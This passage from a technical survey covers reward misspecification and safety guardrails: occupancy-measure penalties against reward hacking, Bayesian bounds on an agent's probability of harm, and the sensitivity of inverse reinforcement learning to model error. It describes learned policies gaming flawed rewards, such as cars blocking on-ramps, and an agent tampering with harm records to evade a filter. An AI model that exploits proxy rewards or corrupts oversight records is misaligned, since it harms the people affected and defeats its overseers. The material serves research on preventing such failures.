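$$\mathbb E_\pi[Z]\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The left side is the improvement in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

The chi-squared divergence appears because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the most that the mean of a quantity with standard deviation 1 can change between the two policies. If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

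Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the inferred return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_{\hat R}$ is the standard deviation of the inferred reward under the reference policy. Any policy that scores at least as high as the reference policy on this objective has a true return no lower than the reference policy's.

Guaranteeing an actual gain is harder. A policy with divergence $\chi^2$ can improve the inferred return by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the lower bound on its true improvement is positive only if it achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 44 per cent for $r=0.9$ and 95 per cent for $r=0.3$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both the inferred and true returns but the lower bound is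 never positive.

### Comparison with the usual penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences, already penalises departure from a reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. The theorem's penalty compares occupancy measures instead of actions, and it grows much faster than the KL divergence for actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

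Comparing policies by their actions can fail badly in long tasks. Suppose a robot starts in a good state and, under the trusted policy, has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it permanently at each step. A new policy that raises this chance to 2 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.004 from the trusted policy in that state. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50 to 34 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee that the true return will not fall.

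They tested the penalties in five environments, with these median true returns over five runs:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
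| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the insulin task, the flawed reward counted the price of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

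Most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy measures. On the insulin task, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.24, the best result of all the penalties. For the language model, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on because it could be exploited too. As in the PG-BROIL experiments, the figures for each penalty come from the setting that did best under the true reward.

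A language model that answers a single prompt takes one action, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The two comparisons differ once tool results or a user's replies affect the model's next input.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The theorem above gives a bound for one inferred reward, but the bound isn't the tightest possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* finds the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the inferred one. The split now goes the other way, with $Z=r\hat Z+W'$, and the adversary controls only $W'$. Since $W'$ has to be uncorrelated with $\hat Z$, it cannot make use of the part of the policy's shift that lies along $\hat Z$. Removing that part from the divergence gives

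$$\mathbb E_\pi[Z]\ \ge\ r\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Z]^2}.$$

For $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and an inferred improvement of 0.9, the new bound is 0.46 and the old one is 0.375. Both bounds are positive exactly when the inferred improvement exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the new bound guarantees larger improvements but doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy that the old one didn't.

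In experiments on the same five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with similar true returns. A variant that assumed the reward was linear in known features did best when the true reward used those features, but lost its advantage when it used others.

Both methods estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$ with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. *Robust Optimization* found that the original method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited situations that the reference policy never did. More training greatly reduced these visits. The paper also bounds the error in the estimated ratio, but the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

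### A bound on any cost

A penalty that protects the true return may still let a robot break a separate limit. In the corridor, suppose the inferred reward is 1 for the short route and the trusted porter takes that route on 10 per cent of trips. The penalised objective is then $(p-0.1)(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})$ for $p$ above 0.1. For any positive $r$, it is largest at $p=1$, which exceeds the limit by 0.7.

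The same inequality can protect the limit directly. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the cost under the reference policy. Then for any policy,

$$J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_0)=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_0)\,\big(c-J_c(\pi_0)\big)\ \le\ \sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

For the porter, $\sigma_c=\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. Moving from a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{0.2^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.9}=0.444,\qquad J_c(\pi)\ \le\ 0.1+0.3\times0.667=0.3,$$

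which is exactly the true cost. To stay within the limit, then, the robot can maximise any reward it likes among policies with

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\ \le\ \frac{\xi-J_c(\pi_0)}{\sigma_c}.$$

This has to be a hard cap, because with a penalty, a large enough inferred reward can outweigh any finite divergence. The cap doesn't depend on $r$, so it holds even if the inferred reward is worthless. Nobody has to know which actions cause the harm, because the mean and standard deviation of the cost can come from records of the porter's trips. Random variation in the recorded costs only makes $\sigma_c$ look larger, which makes the cap stricter. If there are several limits, the robot uses the smallest cap.

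### Rare disasters

For rare harms, it matters a great deal which measure of departure the robot uses. Suppose each of three robots has a budget that just allows it to go from 10 to 30 per cent in the corridor. The budgets are $q=1/3$ for a quantilizer, 0.444 for chi-squared and 0.154 for KL. Now apply the same budgets to rarer events:

| Probability under the reference policy | Highest probability with quantilizer | With chi-squared cap | With KL cap |
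| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.68% | 3.2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.067% | 1.8% |

A quantilizer limits how much likelier each action can become. Caps on the chi-squared and KL divergences limit only an average, so a very rare action can become far likelier without exceeding the cap. In the last row, the chi-squared cap lets a one-in-a-million event become about 670 times as likely, and the KL cap about 17,500 times. The chi-squared bound on expected cost still holds, because a rare disaster has a large standard deviation relative to its mean. But keeping such a disaster rare requires a very small cap, which also stops the robot from improving at its ordinary work.

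A robot can use both a chi-squared cap and a limit on the ratio. The cap gives a better bound for common costs that vary little, and the ratio limit gives a better bound for rare costs.

### What has to be known about the reference policy

All these bounds start from the reference policy's own cost. If the porter takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips, he is already at the limit, and the robot has to imitate him exactly. If he takes it on 40 per cent, even perfect imitation breaks the limit. For a language model, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that its answers are safe. The reference policy's cost can also change with the environment, as in the hospital with two wards on the short corridor, so somebody has to measure it again in the new environment before setting the cap.

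The correlation $r$ is harder to obtain, because it involves the unknown true reward. *Robust Optimization* tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which is a way of choosing a setting, not a measurement of $r$. For a learned reward, a designer could compare its predictions with careful human ratings of the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r\ge1-\epsilon$. (The same proof supports the better bound $r\ge\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$.)

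Such an estimate can miss the harms that matter most. Suppose the inferred reward matches the true reward except that it omits a disaster that lowers the true reward by 100 and happens on one in a million of the reference policy's steps. If the rest of the reward has variance 1, the true correlation $r$ is 0.995. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance of containing no disaster, in which case the designer would estimate $r=1$ and remove the penalty. From such a sample, the designer can conclude only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the disaster's probability is below about 0.03 per cent. At that probability $r$ would be 0.5, and even this figure assumes the disaster is known to lower the reward by no more than 100.

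## Bounding the probability of harm before each action

Records that contain no disaster can still fit a theory under which a disaster is likely. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a robot can use such theories to bound the probability of harm before each action. A shield calculates that probability from a known model of the environment, but this robot has only a posterior over theories of the world, including what counts as harm.

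Suppose a robot has ten theories that fit the data equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Nine predict that a certain trip cannot hurt a patient, and the tenth puts the risk at 30 per cent. The average is 3 per cent, so a robot that blocks trips with an average risk above 5 per cent would go ahead. If the tenth theory is correct, the true risk is six times that limit. Because one theory is correct, the highest estimate can never be below the true risk, so it is a safe bound. When some theories are more plausible than others, the robot also needs a rule for which high estimates it can ignore.

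### Independent data

The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory $\tau^*$. This theory must belong to a countable set, have positive prior probability, and predict a different distribution of observations from every other theory in the set. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1 (Proposition 3.1), so from some point on it is the most plausible theory.

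Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability under theory $\tau$ that the proposed action causes harm, and let $D$ be the data. The robot finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest value of $P(\tau\mid D)\,h(\tau)$, which is both plausible and cautious. Once the true theory is the most plausible,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

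Dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives $h(\tau^*)\le h(\tilde\tau)$, which is Proposition 3.3.

The proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes. Suppose a short trip has a true collision risk of 3 per cent, but the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to a risk of 1 per cent and 0.1 to a risk of 3 per cent. Multiplying each risk by its probability gives 0.009 and 0.003, so the robot picks the 1 per cent theory and underestimates the risk. Each trip raises the log ratio of the true theory's posterior to its rival's by only 0.013 on average. The robot typically needs about 80 trips, including two or three collisions, to pick the right theory.

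### Why the truth rarely becomes implausible

A robot's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. Two theories may also make the same predictions, and then no amount of data can show which is true. The posterior probability of the true theory may therefore never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

Let $w_j$ be the current posterior probability of theory $j$, and $P_j(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$. Write $w_*$ and $P_*$ for the true theory, and let $W_t=1/w_*$. Bayes' rule gives the next value of $W$, and averaging it over observations from the true theory gives

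$$\mathbb E[W_{t+1}]=\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_jP_j(z)}{w_*P_*(z)}\ \le\ \frac1{w_*}\sum_j w_j\sum_z P_j(z)=W_t.$$

The factor $P_*(z)$ cancels, and what remains sums to 1, so $W_t$ never rises on average. This makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W_t$ to a share price. If the price could multiply by $1/\delta$ with a probability above $\delta$, an investor could make money on average from a share that never rises on average.

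With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. For a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.0005. The bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and only one rival. The first observation has probability 0.05 under the true theory and 1 under the rival, and the two make identical predictions after that. With probability 0.05, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.0005 and stays there.

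The result covers all time steps at once, so the robot can check before every action without lowering the confidence level. The stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues lacks this property. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same inequality to build confidence sets for transition probabilities. These sets stay valid whenever the robot checks them, so a shield could use them to update its estimates as data arrive.

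### Two bounds on harm

Proposition 4.3 follows directly from the floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$h(\tau^*)\ \le\ \sup_i\frac{w_i\,h(\tau_i)}{\delta P(\tau^*)},$$

because the true theory is one of those on the right, and its own term is at least $h(\tau^*)$. But with a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the denominator multiplies everything by 2,000. A theory with posterior 0.5 and a harm probability of 1 per cent gives a "bound" of 10, when no probability can exceed 1.

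The stronger bound, Proposition 4.5, is the highest harm probability over a credible set of theories. To build this set, the robot ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The total is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. Therefore, if $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set forever and the bound is never below the true harm probability.

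With a prior of 0.01 on the truth and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. Suppose five theories put the collision risk of a short trip at 0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 50 per cent, and their posteriors are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001:

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on collision risk | Guaranteed probability that the bound always holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0004 | 4 | 10% | 96% |
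| 0.005 | 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1% | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | None |

The last column assumes that the true theory had a prior of 0.01. The posterior average is 0.58 per cent, close to the bound in the last row. The weaker bound of Proposition 4.3 is 900 per cent.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see each arm's random list of ten yes-or-no features. An arm's reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list of the same kind, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior probability. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This represents a conflict between profit and safety. The threshold is about equal to the best arm's mean reward, so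 pulling an arm with that mean causes an explosion half the time.

An episode lasts at most 25 steps. A filter forbids any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit $C$, and the episode also ends if the filter forbids every arm. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared four filters: one that knew the true theory, one that averaged over the posterior, one based on Proposition 3.3, and one based on Proposition 4.5.

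The filter given the truth had almost no deaths when $C$ was small enough, but many at $C=0.1$, because risk accumulates even when the estimate is correct. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying. With averaging, there were no deaths at small $C$, but at larger $C$ there were many, and the agent generally earned less than with the filter given the truth.

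The credible-set filter's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected an arm, so the agent died often. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at $C=0.1$ early deaths began to reduce it. With $\alpha$ near 0, the filter rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The filter based on Proposition 3.3 was as cautious as a credible-set filter with a very small $\alpha$, even though the data were not independent.

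A 95 per cent guarantee here requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. Apart from this guarantee, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the credible set to averaging, and obtaining the guarantee means giving up most of the reward.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, without any filter or deaths. For large $\alpha$, the bound was at or above the true probability of an explosion far more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for arms with a true probability of 0.5, probably because a dangerous arm shares unusually many features with the hidden list, and most plausible theories predict fewer shared features until the data show otherwise. The good overall figure came from safer arms, so a designer who tests such a filter should check its accuracy on dangerous actions separately.

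### When the theories differ in their reward

In the bandit, every theory is a reward function, so the agent infers the reward and the risk together. A robot can likewise infer both from demonstrations. Suppose two theories explain why a porter avoids a ward. Under the first, with prior 0.99, he avoids it because the floor is slow, and a trip through the ward would hurt a patient with probability 0.005. Under the second, with prior 0.01, he avoids it because a trip would hurt a patient with probability 0.2. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer doesn't change their posteriors.

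Proposition 3.3 does not apply, because it requires theories with different predictions. Its rule would always choose the first theory, since $0.99\times0.005$ is greater than $0.01\times0.2$. A 0.95 value at risk would also be 0.005. The credible set with $\alpha=0.0004$ contains both theories and gives a bound of 0.2. The general result therefore works despite the ambiguity of IRL, provided the true reward has enough prior probability.

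The proof of Proposition 4.5 uses only the fact that the true theory is in the set, so the same argument bounds an expected cost. In the corridor example, suppose a short trip may cost 0.8, 1 or 1.5, with posterior probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. A robot that plans with the average cost would make 34 per cent of its trips short, and would exceed the expected-cost limit of 0.3 by 0.21 if the true cost is 1.5. If it plans with the highest cost in the credible set, it makes at most 20 per cent of its trips short and stays within the limit in all three cases, however wrong its estimate of the task reward is.

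### Harmless actions that look dangerous

The guarantee does not limit how cautious the robot can be. A thousand safe trips cannot refute the theory that short trips are safe until the 1,001st, which will hurt someone. If this theory's posterior is above $\alpha$, the robot stops after 1,000 trips and never collects the observation that would prove the theory wrong.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This would build on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that plans for the worst of its most plausible world models but sometimes lets a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. They also prove that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never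 cause a type of event that has not happened before, even if the designers never described that event. This second result covers events up to a chosen level of complexity.

The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which applies it to theories about a demonstrator. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. In a simulated travel agency, where clients quit if the recommendations didn't suit them, the learner asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps and lost no clients in 20 runs. It considered about half a million theories with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, so a learner that can ask for help can sometimes still act on its own when $\alpha$ is tiny.

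Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by the usual standard, both the rate of questions and the excess risk can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the total excess risk must go to zero because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that takes a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it throughout.

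### Priors, approximations and corrupted records

To choose $\alpha$, a designer has to guess the prior probability of an unknown theory. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below that guess. With a million equally likely theories and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005.

The guarantee no longer holds if the true theory is not in the set. Suppose the true risk is 50 per cent, but the robot considers only 40 and 60 per cent. The evidence favours one theory and then the other without settling, and from time to time the 60 per cent theory becomes so implausible that the robot excludes it. The bound is then 40 per cent, which is below the true risk. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the same objection to safety verification more generally, since a policy can pass every check within a wrong class of models and still be catastrophic.

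The calculations are also hard because nobody can list every theory of a hospital. A neural network would have to estimate the posterior and search for the most cautious plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues point out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring these estimates closer to the exact posterior without new data. Until then, small errors can matter a great deal. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.0006 and the network estimates it at 0.0002, a robot with $\alpha=0.0004$ may exclude the true theory. An agent that looks for highly rewarded actions may also find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this.

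Harm records raise a different problem, because one theory may describe when harm occurs and another when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions and their relative plausibility does not change, so a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both in the set. If the recording fails, the new data favour the second theory, perhaps strongly. The filter can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm, but it may no longer block later attempts once one has succeeded.

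The same reasoning helps with the faulty bumper from the section on known rules, which registered only half of all collisions. A 1 per cent collision risk with a faulty bumper produces the same records as a 0.5 per cent risk with a working one. A robot that keeps both theories uses the higher figure, 1 per cent.

### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail for powerful AI systems that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The short-term version would adapt existing language models.

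*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to averaging the probability of harm over theories. Its guardrail uses a predictor trained to approximate the posterior, and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. If only one theory predicts harm, the average can therefore still be low. Safety here means a low probability of harm under the exact posterior, which may differ from the probability under the true theory.

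Their theorem bounds the probability of another danger, that training produces a predictor which underestimates harm in a coordinated way, by $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with a similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. The proof adds up the probabilities over all levels of loss. Nobody can compute either factor directly.

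The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small assumes that serious harm requires many separate errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages for each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But the theorem does not assume independence, and the fraction could be as high as 1 per cent if one misunderstanding about vulnerable users caused all 10,000 errors.

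The paper also has to assume that the risks from many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable total. It suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers, much as some shields divide one among a robot's actions.

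## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

The guardrails in the last section work only if the true theory is among those the robot considers. When the robot learns from a demonstrator, each theory includes a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. The usual models are optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice and maximum causal entropy, but people fit none of them exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this mismatch "behavioral misspecification" and notes that the assumed model still implies a well-defined reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's. The algorithm can therefore converge to the wrong reward.

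### What a correct model leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even if the model is right. For a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrator, Skalse and Abate prove that perfect knowledge of the policy determines the reward up to exactly two kinds of change: the potential shaping described in the first section, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. If a trip is equally likely to end at either of two doors, a reward of 1 at both is equivalent to 0 at one and 2 at the other. If the robot doesn't know $\beta$ or the entropy weight, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. An optimal demonstrator reveals much less, because any change that keeps the same actions optimal fits equally well.

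Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the difference in return between any two policies in the original environment. The ambiguity is therefore harmless if the new task differs only in its starting place or cost limit. It is also harmless if the robot adds a known reward for the new task, as long as it knows the scale.

Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, the rewards that fit the behaviour include some that rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders. The result assumes that any function of state, action and next state could be the reward. For a change of discount factor, it also assumes that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next.

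### A distance between rewards

The largest error at any state, which an earlier section used to bound regret, is a poor measure of how much two rewards disagree. Multiplying a reward by ten creates a large error but changes no decision, whereas 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but recommend opposite actions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both problems. The standard version takes three steps:

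1. Canonicalise. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length, $c(R)$.
2. Normalise. Divide by that length to get $s(R)=c(R)/\|c(R)\|$, or leave it at zero if $c(R)=0$.
3. Measure. The distance is $d(R,\hat R)=\tfrac12\|s(R)-s(\hat R)\|$.

The distance between two rewards is $d=\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them after canonicalisation. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

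Suppose the robot makes repeated trips and can also go through the kitchen. Every trip starts from the same state, so shaping can only add a constant, and canonicalising means subtracting the average:

| | Long way | Short corridor | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Inferred reward | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| True, canonicalised | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Inferred, canonicalised | 1 | 2 | −3 |
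| True, normalised | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Inferred, normalised | 0.27 | 0.53 | −0.80 |

Half the length of the difference between the last two rows is 0.35.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds regret from above. If $\hat R$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_R(\pi_1)-J_R(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi)-\min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R),$$

where $U$ depends only on the environment. To see why, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures. Canonicalising doesn't affect differences in return, so the left side equals $\|c(R)\|\,s(R)\cdot\Delta$. Since $\hat R$ does not prefer $\pi_1$, $s(\hat R)\cdot\Delta\le0$, and therefore

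$$s(R)\cdot\Delta\ \le\ \big(s(R)-s(\hat R)\big)\cdot\Delta\ \le\ 2d\,\|\Delta\|\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The length $\|c(R)\|$ is at most a fixed multiple of the range of returns, because a canonicalised reward must be zero if it makes all policies equally good.

In the example, the inferred reward gives the same value to always taking the long way as to a policy that takes the short way 80 per cent of the time and goes through the kitchen otherwise. Under the true reward, which has a range of 1, the second policy is worse by 0.6 per trip. The derivation above gives a bound of 0.70. A robot that maximises the inferred reward always takes the short way and loses 0.5 per trip.

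Theorem 2 gives a matching lower bound. For some positive constant $L$, there is always a pair of policies for which trusting $\hat R$ loses at least $L\cdot d$ of the range. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds is therefore equivalent to this one up to constant factors. Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and apply to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor.

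Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Their distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances. In a simulation with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards and 1.71 for two opposite ones. Such an estimate can rank candidate rewards, but it is too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

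### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this distance to work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes too inaccurate. They call a model $\varepsilon$-robust to a different kind of demonstrator if every reward inferred from that demonstrator under the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. The definition also requires that the model identifies rewards to within $\varepsilon$ when it is correct, and that it can account for anything the demonstrator might do.

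For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models, their Theorem 1 gives an exact condition. The demonstrator must act just as the model predicts for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A porter who irrationally avoids lifts is harmless if he behaves like a rational porter who slightly dislikes them. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, "slightly" allows a change of up to 20 per cent of the length of the canonicalised reward. (The 2024 paper prints about half that, which Skalse and Abate correct in their longer paper.)

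The longer paper also describes the errors that do no damage at all:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Includes a wrong entropy weight | Wrong entropy weight only |

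The last column matters when there is a cost limit. If the short corridor is the best route but the limit allows the robot to use it on only 30 per cent of trips, the robot must also identify the second-best route. It may pick the wrong one if the demonstrator takes the best route most often but chooses oddly among the others.

A wrong $\beta$ does not affect the ranking, but it changes the scale of the inferred reward, which matters if the robot combines that reward with something else. For example, if the robot knows that the task reward is 1 and the porter takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips, it infers a constraint penalty of 1.85 with an assumed entropy weight of 1, and 2.69 with an assumed weight of 2. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows the policy exactly.

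*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates a robot watching a demonstrator who is still learning which of four options is best. The robot is wrong about how uncertain the demonstrator was at the start. The resulting errors are largest at the beginning and generally shrink as the demonstrator gathers data.

### Small errors in the discount or the transition model

Suppose a porter can go straight to a patient's room, for a reward of 0, or stop at a store room first. Entering the store room earns nothing and leaving it earns −1. The porter's discount factor is 0.9, so stopping is worth −0.9. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and knows $\beta$ can infer only that the entry reward $a$ and the exit reward $b$ satisfy $a+0.91b=-0.9$. The pair $a=90.1$, $b=-100$ satisfies this equation. A robot that used these rewards with the correct discount factor would stop at the store room,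 because stopping would be worth $90.1-90=0.1$.

This is the mechanism behind Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4. If a model cannot detect potential shaping, and the assumed and actual discount factors differ at all, the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. (They describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but their formula puts orthogonal rewards 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.)

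Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors in the transition probabilities, using redistribution. For example, suppose a move to the right on a slippery floor is equally likely to end directly to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two. Both average 1, so no behaviour on this floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the move always ends directly to the right, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. The theorem applies even if the probabilities are wrong for only one action in one state.

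Both theorems allow any reward function, but smaller errors cause problems only with more extreme rewards. If only one move in a hundred slips, the second reward must assign 199 to the diagonals. In the store-room example, if both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of stopping by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards to avoid their results, though the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

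A simpler precaution is to plan with the same discount and transition model that the robot used for inference. In the store-room example, a robot that plans with a discount of 0.91 values stopping at −0.9 and goes straight to the room, as the porter does. More generally, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour reveals how much each action loses relative to the best one, and these losses are the same whatever discount the robot assumes. The discount error then affects only how heavily the robot weighs later losses. Skalse and Abate's distance evaluates both rewards under a single discount, so their theorem doesn't cover this case. The precaution no longer helps if the robot moves to a new environment, or if somebody corrects the discount without repeating the inference.

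### Nearly indifferent demonstrators

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 shows that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two rewards can be almost 1 apart and still produce policies that are arbitrarily close.

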